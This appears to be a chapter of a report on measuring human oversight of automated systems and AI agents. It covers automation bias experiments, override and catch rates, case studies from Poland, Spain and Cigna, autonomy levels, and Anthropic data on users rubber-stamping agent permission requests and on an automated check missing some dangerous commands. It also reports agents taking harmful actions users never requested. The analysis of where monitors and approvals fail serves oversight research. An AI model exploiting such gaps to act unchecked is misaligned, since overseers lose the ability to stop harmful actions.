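In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in the UK whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group worked alone, three groups saw an AI's yes-or-no recommendation in some form, and one could explore the AI's evidence but was not given its answer. The AI was right 70% of the time.

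All the groups were about equally accurate, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone, and 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation. People who saw only the evidence kept nearly the same standard as those without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw a plain recommendation. An organisation would have to decide whether a more independent judgement is worth two-thirds more staff time when it is no more accurate on average. The extra time may be worthwhile in criminal investigations, where accepting a false match is worse than missing a true one.

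Benk and Miller's result also counts against the common idea that a system should help its overseer by giving reasons. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. A plausible reason is that explanations help only people who check them, and others take them as a sign of quality.

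The most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the least experienced, a difference of about 26 percentage points. But that experience takes years to gain, and the difference may also reflect who stays in the profession. There is less evidence that short exercises help. In the University of Washington study, some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before they read the CVs. They seemed about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

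*Planted errors.* Employers plant errors to measure how well a reviewer catches them, and this may also keep her alert. The argument for this rests largely on the finding that people miss rare things. Suppose the insurer whose software makes two errors in 1,000 claims plants 18 more. If the clerk adjusts to the new rate, her catch rate rises from 24% back to 64%, and she catches 0.8 more real errors per 1,000 claims. She also makes about 33 more false overrides. If a missed error costs the insurer only ten times as much as a false override, it loses money by planting errors.

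Planted errors are more worth using where missing an error does far more harm than overriding a correct price. They would also help if they kept the clerk attentive, because she would then catch more errors without overriding more correct prices. An experiment would have to count both kinds of mistake to distinguish better attention from a greater readiness to override.

### How far the results apply to daily work

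The AI's error rates in these experiments are much higher than a company would accept. The AI was wrong for 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and for half of the doctors' cases. Researchers need many errors because they have only an hour or so with each participant. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, the measured catch rates, including the radiologists' 20% to 46%, may overstate how many errors people would catch from a system that fails once in 1,000 cases.

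Other features of the laboratory may make people look worse at catching errors than they are. A doctor in a hospital can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and she may be more careful when a mistake could hurt someone. A recruiter may have more than four minutes. The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare staff in the UK who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. They may know things about a family that aren't in the algorithm's data.

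In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, legal scholar Jake Goldenfein objects to the whole approach, arguing that researchers try to draw general conclusions from "highly stylised experiments", as if human oversight were a single thing. A person who makes the final decision on a loan has a different job from one who operates a machine, and a different relationship with the employer. The European and American hiring studies support him, since both tested how people choose job applicants but reached very different results on how closely people follow AI.

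His objection is a good reason not to apply one workplace's catch rate to another, but a less convincing reason to ignore the experiments, because they test whether a safeguard can fail under partly favourable conditions. The doctors had recent AI training, and the European professionals had an explicit warning. A company that relies on training or warnings alone should therefore have to show that they work better in its own offices.

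An organization that uses an AI system could run the same kind of experiment with its own staff, system and workload. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes such tests and two difficulties with them: they take expertise and money, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them.

In some jobs the company would also struggle to say what counts as an error. An experimenter who has altered a diagnosis knows the right one, but people may disagree about which of two applicants an unbiased recruiter would have chosen. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this makes automation bias hard to prove in law, and that expert testimony appears to be the only workable proof for now. An expert could tell a court how often people in experiments followed biased advice, but a rejected applicant would still have to show what happened to her own application.

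## Measuring control in systems already in use

An inspector who wants to know how much control an office's staff keep over an AI system usually starts with existing records, because few offices can stop work for an experiment. She can look up how often reviewers changed the system's output and how long they spent on each case. With more effort, she can plant errors, have someone recheck old decisions or interview the reviewers.

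### The override rate

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change. It is easy to measure because software often stores both the system's output and the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if reviewers agree with the system too often.

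The rate combines the failure rate (f), the catch rate (c) and the share of correct outputs wrongly changed (g):

override rate = f × c + (1 − f) × g

Very different values of f, c and g can give the same rate. Suppose three reviewers each check 10,000 decisions a year and change 200 of them, or 2%.

| Reviewer | Errors by the system | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Catch rate | Wrong decisions after review |
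|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | 200 | 190 | 10 | 95% | 20 |
| Careless | 1,000 | 190 | 10 | 19% | 820 |
| Random | 200 | 4 | 196 | 2% | 392 |

The random reviewer changes every fiftieth decision without reading it and leaves almost twice as many wrong decisions as the system made alone. An inspector could discover this by checking her 200 overrides, of which only 4 are right. The same check wouldn't separate the vigilant reviewer from the careless one, because each has 190 correct overrides. To tell them apart, the inspector has to look at the 9,800 decisions each of them accepted. Records of how often people approve AI agents' actions can't separate vigilant reviewers from careless ones either.

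A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. Green cites evidence that US judges often override algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, usually with worse results, and that they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, overriding many of their tool's errors. If regulators set a minimum override rate, an employer could meet it by telling staff to change decisions at random.

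### Job centres in Poland

From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups according to their supposed chances of finding work. The group determined what help a person could apply for, and most people in the lowest group, about a third of the total, were offered none. Counsellors could move someone to a different group. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases.

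About half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a group at least once. This is consistent with the 0.58% figure. There were 234 unemployed people per counsellor on average, so 0.58% amounts to one or two changes each.

Counsellors may have disagreed with the software more often than they changed its results. They had to type a justification for each change, the ministry could check these justifications, and a message on the screen reminded them that the system recorded all changes. They also had little time, as the average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, reports in *Poland* that staff also feared trouble with their supervisors. In a government evaluation, 80% of local job centres said that the system should change.

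Counsellors also influenced the results in a way the override rate does not measure. They entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions and had to fit what people told them into fixed options. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person who seemed to lack only an address, and poor job-search skills and self-presentation for one with poor hygiene. The software used her choice to calculate the person's group. If she accepted that group, the log showed no override, even though she had helped determine the result.

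None of these figures measures how often the software put people in the wrong group. The counsellors could have caught every error if it was wrong in 0.58% of cases, but at most 3% of the errors if it was wrong in 20%. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, but that isn't an error rate. An error rate would be hard to calculate because people in the lowest group received so little help that nobody could see how they would have done with more. The government decided to abolish the system by the end of 2019, after the Constitutional Court objected to how the rules on personal data had been made.

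### Police risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a current or former partner will be abused again. Officials say officers accept its scores about 95% of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

The EDPS attributes the same figure to Eticas' external audit, *Auditoría Externa del sistema VioGén* (2022). But the audit took it from an earlier publication, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study. Several of the reports that seem to confirm the figure may therefore rest on that one study, though the officials' statement is more recent.

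According to AlgorithmWatch, officers can raise a score by hand. If they can't also lower one, the 95% includes scores that officers thought were too high but couldn't correct.

Spain has more information about outcomes than Poland had. According to the Interior Ministry, about 8% of women scored as negligible risk and 14% of those scored as low risk reported further harm. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, and found that 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk.

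Even these figures don't show how often VioGén was wrong, because a low risk isn't zero. If half of the women with high scores suffered further harm, 14% might reasonably count as "low". If only 15% of them did, the scores would be almost useless. Police protection makes this comparison harder. For example, police give women at the highest risk an alarm button, so if no attack follows, either the score was too high or the protection worked.

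The 98 cases are also all deaths, so they leave out any women who survived because an officer raised their score. An inspector would need to count those women to calculate a catch rate.

### How long reviews take

Review times can show that a reviewer didn't have time to do her job. Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used an algorithm to flag claims for tests and treatments that the company didn't accept for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, examined internal records with The Capitol Forum and found that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

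An average may include a few careful reviews among many quick ones, but the totals for individual doctors also suggest that reviews were quick. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked eight hours a day for 40 days and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50.

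Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to pay for routine screenings faster by automatically approving claims with the right codes.

The times are strong evidence that the doctors didn't read patient files, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. A simple list of accepted tests could be right almost every time, in which case a careful doctor would have changed few decisions. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved.

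Appeals would not settle the question either. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, which would be about 15,000 of the 300,000. One patient who appealed was a doctor whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it had been medically necessary. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so a high success rate among appeals would not mean the other denials were wrong as often.

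Long review times are much weaker evidence than short ones. A reviewer may open a file, answer the phone and come back ten minutes later. If her employer sets a minimum time, she can wait for it to pass.

Employers may also use the same records to shorten reviews. ProPublica later reported that Cigna gave more than 70 of its doctors a spreadsheet that let them compare how many cases each had handled. One manager called it the "productivity dashboard", and three former medical directors took it to mean that the company valued speed.

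### Planted errors

The inspector can measure the catch rate more directly by planting errors, because she then knows which outputs are wrong. With 50 planted errors, she could easily distinguish the three reviewers who each changed 2% of decisions. The vigilant reviewer would catch about 48, the careless one nine or ten, and the random one a single error.

Some security staff who screen bags by X-ray already work with planted errors. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, software that adds a realistic but fictional threat to an image at unpredictable times. The screener learns at once whether she spotted it. This feedback helps to train her, but it may also teach her what the fictional items look like, and she could become better at finding them than real weapons.

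The careless reviewer may still seem vigilant if the inspector plants only the kinds of error she notices, such as missing signatures.

Someone also has to remove each planted error before it does harm. This is easy with an imaginary knife in a suitcase. But if an inspector gave a Spanish police officer a falsely low score for a real woman, and the officer accepted it, the woman could be left without protection. The inspector could use closed cases in a separate exercise instead, but the officers would know nobody was in danger and might behave differently.

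### Rechecking old decisions

An inspector can recheck a random sample of decisions to find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. The sample needs to include both the decisions the reviewer accepted and those the reviewer changed.

Suppose the inspector rechecks all 200 of the careless reviewer's overrides and a random 300 of the 9,800 decisions she accepted. The inspector finds 190 justified overrides and about 25 errors among the 300. At that error rate, all 9,800 accepted decisions would contain roughly 820 errors, so the estimated catch rate is 190 / (190 + 820), or 19%.

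The sample of 300 from the vigilant reviewer will probably contain no errors. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the decisions the reviewer accepted, or 98, could still be wrong. The inspector can therefore conclude only that the reviewer's catch rate is at least about 66%. To show that it is at least 90%, the inspector would have to recheck about 1,400 accepted decisions without finding an error. Confirming that a reviewer is good therefore takes a much larger sample than detecting a poor one.

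In some jobs, it soon becomes clear whether a decision was right. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In other jobs, an auditor can only form a second opinion. She may make the same mistake as the first reviewer if she has the same incomplete file, and she may simply agree with the original decision if she can see it. The EDPS describes avoiding the second problem by having two people assess a case without knowing each other's conclusions.

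The EDPS also points out that rechecking comes too late for anyone the decision has already harmed, and doesn't help people whose cases aren't in the sample. It recommends samples that represent different groups of people, with more checks on high-risk cases and on those where the system's confidence is low. An inspector who uses such a sample has to adjust for the extra cases of these kinds, or she will probably overstate the overall error rate.

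### Asking and watching the reviewers

Interviews can explain why reviewers behave as they do. The Polish counsellors told researchers how they chose an answer for a homeless person, which an override log would not have recorded. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, combined several methods and found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all affected how staff oversaw it. If an inspector learned from interviews that counsellors were afraid of their supervisors, the inspector would know that a better screen wouldn't solve the problem.

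But people don't always know how a system influences them, or want to admit it. In the University of Washington hiring experiment, participants who called the AI's recommendations poor had often followed them. A counsellor may hesitate to tell an inspector that she accepts every result without reading it.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by observing people at work. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high or very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's past and to certain risk factors.

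These transcripts suggest that a caseworker's control may vary with the score. If she ignores middling scores, an error in one does little harm. But if an extreme score is wrong, the family depends on her to recognise the mistake. The explanations don't show whether the caseworkers were right to disagree. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) propose combining surveys of how often people override AI with observation of their everyday work, because the phrase "human in the loop" describes so little of what the human does.

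### How much of the outcome depends on the person

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, take a different approach and measure how much a person contributes to the outcome. They divide the work into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A person and a machine may share any of these steps. The person's responsibility is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known:

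responsibility = H(outcome | machine) / H(outcome)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and is calculated as −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The top of the fraction is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows what the machine contributed but not what the person did.

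Suppose a lender's software recommends approving half of all applicants and refusing the rest, and a clerk makes the final decision. She overrules recommendations to approve and to refuse equally often.

| Recommendations the clerk changes | Uncertainty left once the recommendation is known | Her responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 0% |
| 2% | 0.14 bits | 14% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 47% |
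| 50% | 1 bit | 100% |

A clerk who changes half of the recommendations gets 100% even if she decides by tossing a coin. The vigilant, careless and random reviewers would all get 14% if their overrides were spread evenly over approvals and refusals. "Responsibility" here means influence on the outcome, good or bad, so the percentage isn't enough to decide who is to blame.

To calculate the measure, an inspector needs the machine's output and the final decision in enough cases to estimate how often each combination occurs. If the machine also selected or analysed the information the clerk saw, the inspector needs a record of that too. She doesn't need to know which decisions were right, so she can use the measure even where nobody can find out. For the same reason, the measure can't replace the catch rate.

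Published figures from Poland allow a rough calculation. About two-thirds of unemployed people were in the middle group, about 30% in the lowest and most of the rest in the highest, which gives an entropy of about 1.1 bits. Counsellors changed the software's recommended group in only 0.58% of cases, so once the recommendation was known, at most about 0.06 bits of uncertainty remained about the final group. The counsellors' responsibility was therefore at most about 5%. This estimate counts only their overrides, not their influence on the answers entered into the software.

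### Checklists and experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum compare two ways to check whether an organisation meets a legal duty of human oversight. An auditor could work through a checklist or test whether the overseers catch errors.

A checklist based on Article 14 of the AI Act might ask whether the overseer has had suitable training and been told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Auditors can answer these questions easily and repeat them at every site. But an organisation can meet every item on the checklist while its overseers catch almost no errors. The Polish job centres could have met the item "staff can override the result", although counsellors changed fewer than one result in 100.

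Adding more questions helps only up to a point. An auditor could also ask about the overseer's skills or how long she may work without a break, and could always add more questions. But each answer would describe the conditions for control rather than how much control the overseer has.

The second approach is to run an experiment like those with doctors and recruiters, but with the organisation's own overseers and system. Researchers can also compare designs, for example to see which kind of explanation helps overseers most. Such experiments provide direct evidence, but they cost much more than a checklist, and one study may not be enough for a reliable conclusion.

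Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest running the experiment only where the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. This would save money, but a badly run office with good paperwork could clearly pass the checklist and avoid the experiment. An auditor could guard against this by also running the experiment at a few randomly chosen offices that passed.

Neither approach has an agreed pass mark. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation text on EU data protection law, notes that nobody has fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify whatever it had done as the best option available. Small companies without a compliance department would struggle most to know whether they were following the law.

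A single minimum catch rate for every system would make little sense. Catching 70% of failures may be enough for software that fails once in a million cases but far too little for software that fails once in 100. Standards could instead limit the harm that remains after review, which would require organisations to measure both the system's failure rate and the overseer's catch rate.

### Who should test, and how often

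The organisation that uses the system has the logs and the staff but has a reason to want a good result, while an outsider is more independent but may not get access. Eticas offered the Spanish authorities a free and confidential audit of VioGén, and officials welcomed the offer but never accepted it. From 2021, Eticas therefore investigated from the outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with survivors of domestic violence. The published evaluations of VioGén had been fairly positive, but critics object that the researchers who produced them work on the tool with the government, according to The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022).

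Spanish law requires audits of public bodies' automated decisions only when no human is involved. Eticas points out that VioGén is exempt because police officers can change its scores, though they rarely do. So the law doesn't require the audit that could show how much difference the officers make.

One solution is for the organisation to provide its logs and let its staff take part, while an outside auditor chooses the planted errors, decides when to use them and rechecks a sample of decisions.

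There is no agreed schedule for repeating such tests, but system updates, staff changes and a heavier workload are all good reasons to repeat them.

An organisation could also plant a few errors every week. If it planted five a week, a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 70% would show up within ten weeks as about 35 catches out of 50 instead of 45, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

### When nobody has measured the catch rate

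A regulator without a measurement still has to decide how much testing the system needs. The cautious choice is to assume that human overseers catch none of its failures. If she assumes they catch 90% and they actually catch 20%, eight times as many failures get through as she expected. Assuming zero when the true rate is 90% makes the developer run ten times as many tests as necessary.

Unnecessary tests cost money and can delay a system that would help people. But the organisation can avoid them by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch, whereas the people harmed when it overestimates that number usually have no way to correct it. Reviewers can stay in place while the organisation assumes they catch nothing. They may still catch errors, and the organisation can include those in its estimate of human control once it has evidence.

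Green would set a stricter rule for governments. An agency would have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves its staff's decisions. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the case for it. This would stop an agency from using a human reviewer to excuse a bad system.

However, an agency can't collect evidence from daily work before the system is in use. It could first test the system on old cases, then run a small trial in which independent staff recheck its decisions before they take effect. The agency would also need to measure how often its staff make mistakes without the system, because rejecting a flawed system does no good if the existing process is worse.

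## AI agents whose supervision varies from action to action

An AI system can give a person a lot of control over one action and none over the next. This is common with AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails or running code rather than only producing text. A veterinary clinic's agent might look up free appointments without asking anyone, move bookings and list the changes at the end of the day, and ask the receptionist before ordering medicine.

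The receptionist is more likely to catch some kinds of mistake than others, so the clinic would have to estimate a separate catch rate for each kind of action. She can stop a wrong order if she notices the mistake. She can undo a wrongly moved booking only if she reads the list in time, and she will probably never learn that the agent overlooked a free slot. If all three kinds of mistake were equally likely and did equal damage, the lookups would need the most testing under the 2019 principle.

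A user's control over an agent can change in the middle of a task. If she clicks "don't ask again" on the tenth order, the agent places the eleventh without her approval, although its software hasn't changed.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by what the user does while the agent works. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to help her understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. The agent has the same model and tools at every level.

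| Level | User's role | How they do the research | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report when she asks | She directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, with the agent reading reports while the user analyses data | She can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
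| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks her which topics to explore further | She can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses its own sources and data, and asks only for passwords or a confirmation | She approves or rejects what it brings to her |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | She can read its activity log and switch it off |

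Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask for approval before every step, or let an agent that can only do arithmetic run all day without supervision.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to sort their own agents by risk, adopts these levels and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher ones. This approach resembles the 2019 principle but is closer to the expert group's 2018 draft, because it ties governance to the agent's design rather than to what a person can do.

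The levels are an imperfect guide to human oversight because the "user" in the definitions can be another AI agent, so a level 2 agent that constantly consults its user may have no human watching it.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, object to ranking agents on any single scale of autonomy. They would separately assess what an agent has the authority to change, how long its goals and permissions last, and how directly its actions affect the world. Even if an agent asks for approval at the same points, it is much more dangerous when it edits a hospital's live records than when it edits a copy. Zhu and Cai also warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

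The clinic's agent doesn't fit a single level either, since the receptionist is an approver for medicine orders and at most an observer for lookups. The levels are more useful for describing each kind of action than for describing the whole agent.

### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", digital documents that set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

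A certificate could also help developers decide what to test. For agents at levels 4 and 5, Feng and colleagues suggest more rigorous evaluation of the parts that make long-term plans. At levels 2 and 3, developers might concentrate on whether the agent asks for advice at the right moments.

A certificate would limit the agent's behaviour without showing how well people respond to its requests. Even if the clinic had proof that its agent always asks before ordering medicine, the receptionist might approve ten times the right dose. Feng and colleagues recognise that approvals at level 4 can become "meaningless rubber stamping". They also point out that an agent may be no safer at level 4 than at level 5 if one simple approval from the user allows the same dangerous result.

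To measure an agent's level, they suggest first letting it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, a person becomes a little more involved in each round until it does. One weakness is that this test measures how much help an agent needs, not whether it waits for help. An agent that often fails and never asks for help could get a low level because it needs a person to reach that rate, even though it leaves that person very little control.

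### How often people approve and interrupt agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has published some of the most detailed figures on how people supervise agents. The figures come from its own customers and mostly concern Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action.

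New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: as users gain experience, they go from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more harmful actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had enough help. If experienced users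 also give the agent longer jobs, interrupting 9% of turns could mean they interrupt less often per action.

Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the actions, and couldn't see whether staff at those companies reviewed the work later. Since nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, the figures may not apply to agents in hospitals or banks.

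### What a 97% approval rate leaves out

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Like the override rate, this figure alone doesn't show how many harmful actions people stop, since the 3% they reject may include all of the dangerous commands or none of them.

The approval rate also depends on which actions require a request. Suppose a programmer receives 1,000 requests and rejects 30. Of the requests she approved, 900 were for routine commands that she always approves, so she permanently allows the agent to run those commands. In the next batch of the same work, she receives 100 requests and again rejects 30. Her approval rate has fallen from 97% to 70%, but she has stopped as many actions as before.

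Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented to them, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands. However, a programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe plans.

To measure the catch rate directly, a research company hired by Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

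The testers may have been less careful than a programmer whose files were at risk, because they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. This doesn't easily explain why they did worse in longer sessions, since they had as little to lose at the start. The decline fits the idea that people stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones, although the people who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others.

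Anthropic ran the same commands through "auto mode", an automated check that reviews each action in place of the user. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
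| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, the automated check reduced the number of dangerous commands that got through from 910 to 116, which more than made up for the loss of human approval. Like a built-in limit, the check made the whole system fail less often but did not give the user more control. Under the 2019 principle, a company that replaces human approval with such a check therefore needs more evidence about the system, including tests of the check itself.

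Adding a tester to the automated check would have helped very little. Of the 116 commands that the check allowed, testers refused only six, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16. Commands that were hard for the check to recognise were apparently hard for people to recognise too.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the results, Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation requests don't keep people safe. But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader safety claims. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that need fewer interruptions. Its published comparison also leaves out how often the testers and the check refused safe commands, so it can't show which did better overall.

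Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have had riskier projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

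### Why longer tasks make step-by-step review harder

An agent that can do more work without help also produces more actions for someone to check. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Anthropic, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

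The five hours describe how difficult the tasks are for people. Zhu and Cai point out that this measure doesn't indicate how long an agent can safely work unattended. A model that succeeds half the time may do harm in some of its failures.

Suppose an agent needs 500 actions to finish a task. A programmer who spends 30 seconds reviewing each one needs more than four hours. If she spends three seconds on each, she finishes in 25 minutes but may notice very little. Among the agents built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex ones. Anthropic says this is likely in part because many steps are hard to approve, and in part because experienced users allow agents more independence.

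Longer tasks also give an agent more opportunities to fail. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, a task with ten actions has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. With 500 actions, the chance rises to about 5%. To keep the longer task's risk at 1 in 1,000, the developer must reduce the chance of harm per action to about 1 in 500,000.

Testers should usually count whole tasks rather than actions, because one early misunderstanding can affect everything the agent does afterwards. Counting the 500 actions in one task as 500 independent tests would therefore exaggerate the evidence. Under the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 tasks without harm to support a claim that at most 1 in 1,000 tasks causes harm. That number is the same whether each task has ten actions or 500, but longer tasks take much more time to run and check.

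### Approvals that depend on risk and past performance

Under graduated autonomy, whether an agent needs approval for an action depends on how risky the action is and how easily someone can reverse it. The organisation removes some of these approval requirements as the agent proves reliable. For example, an agent might read files freely from the start but need permission to delete one until it has a long record of deleting the right ones.

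Reviewing only irreversible actions can save a great deal of time. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, a reviewer has about four decisions to make in a task with 500 actions and can spend several minutes on each. The organisation would also have to require approval for reversible actions that can do harm before anyone reverses them, such as publishing a patient's records for an hour.

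An approval step works only if the agent stops at the right actions. Suppose the agent asks for approval before 80% of its harmful actions, and its user recognises half of those as harmful. She then catches 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of the harmful actions, unless she has another way to notice them. Feng and colleagues consider it an open problem how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. For actions that a computer can easily identify, such as payments or deletions, the organisation can use separate software to require approval, so that the approval step doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

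The clinic example shows how an approval step might end. Suppose a chain of clinics uses the agent to move about 100 bookings a day, with a receptionist approving each change. The chain tolerates one harmful change, such as one that delays a sick animal's treatment, per 1,000 changes. For six weeks, a second employee independently checks every change the agent proposes, so that the count of harmful changes includes any the receptionist missed.

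In that time, the agent proposes 3,000 changes to routine appointments and 60 to urgent ones, and none would have done harm. By the rule of three, the chain can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 routine changes are harmful, so it can stop requiring approval for them. For urgent changes, it can only be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 20 are harmful, so the receptionist should keep approving those. The receptionist then makes about two decisions a day instead of 100. The record provides no evidence about medicine orders, which are a different kind of action.

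The chain also needs to know if the agent gets worse. Suppose the failure rate has risen to 1 in 100 and an employee rechecks 50 random changes a week. She has about an 87% chance of finding at least one harmful change within four weeks. By then the agent will have made about 20 harmful changes. If that is too many, the chain could check more changes or delay each one for a day so that staff can cancel it.

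### What happens after a model update

Two months later, the supplier replaces the AI model inside the agent. The 3,000 checked changes are evidence about the old model. The new model may be better on average but still make a mistake the old one never made, just as a repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault.

Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, such an update would invalidate the agent's certificate, as would a new tool or a move to a different environment, and the developer would have to apply for a renewal. The certifying body could work faster if the change was minor and the argument for the previous version still held. Zhu and Cai similarly treat the model, the software around it, its environment and whoever gives it authority as one system, because changing the software alone can alter the results.

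The most cautious response would be to restore the approval step after each model update and start collecting evidence again. But if the supplier updates the model every month and the chain needs six weeks of evidence, the receptionist will never stop approving changes.

The chain could instead run the 3,000 saved requests through the new model, using a copy of the booking system. Suppose the new model proposes the same change in 2,900 cases. Staff have already checked those, so they need to examine only the other 100. If they find nothing harmful, and the saved requests still resemble current ones, the 3,000 cases support the same limit for the new model. Staff could do this in a day or two.

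This shortcut works less well for long tasks. If the new model acts differently at step 3 of 500, every later step may differ too, and someone has to judge the whole task again. For agents that do long tasks, the chain might keep using the old model while it gathers evidence on the new one.

### Models that recognise a test

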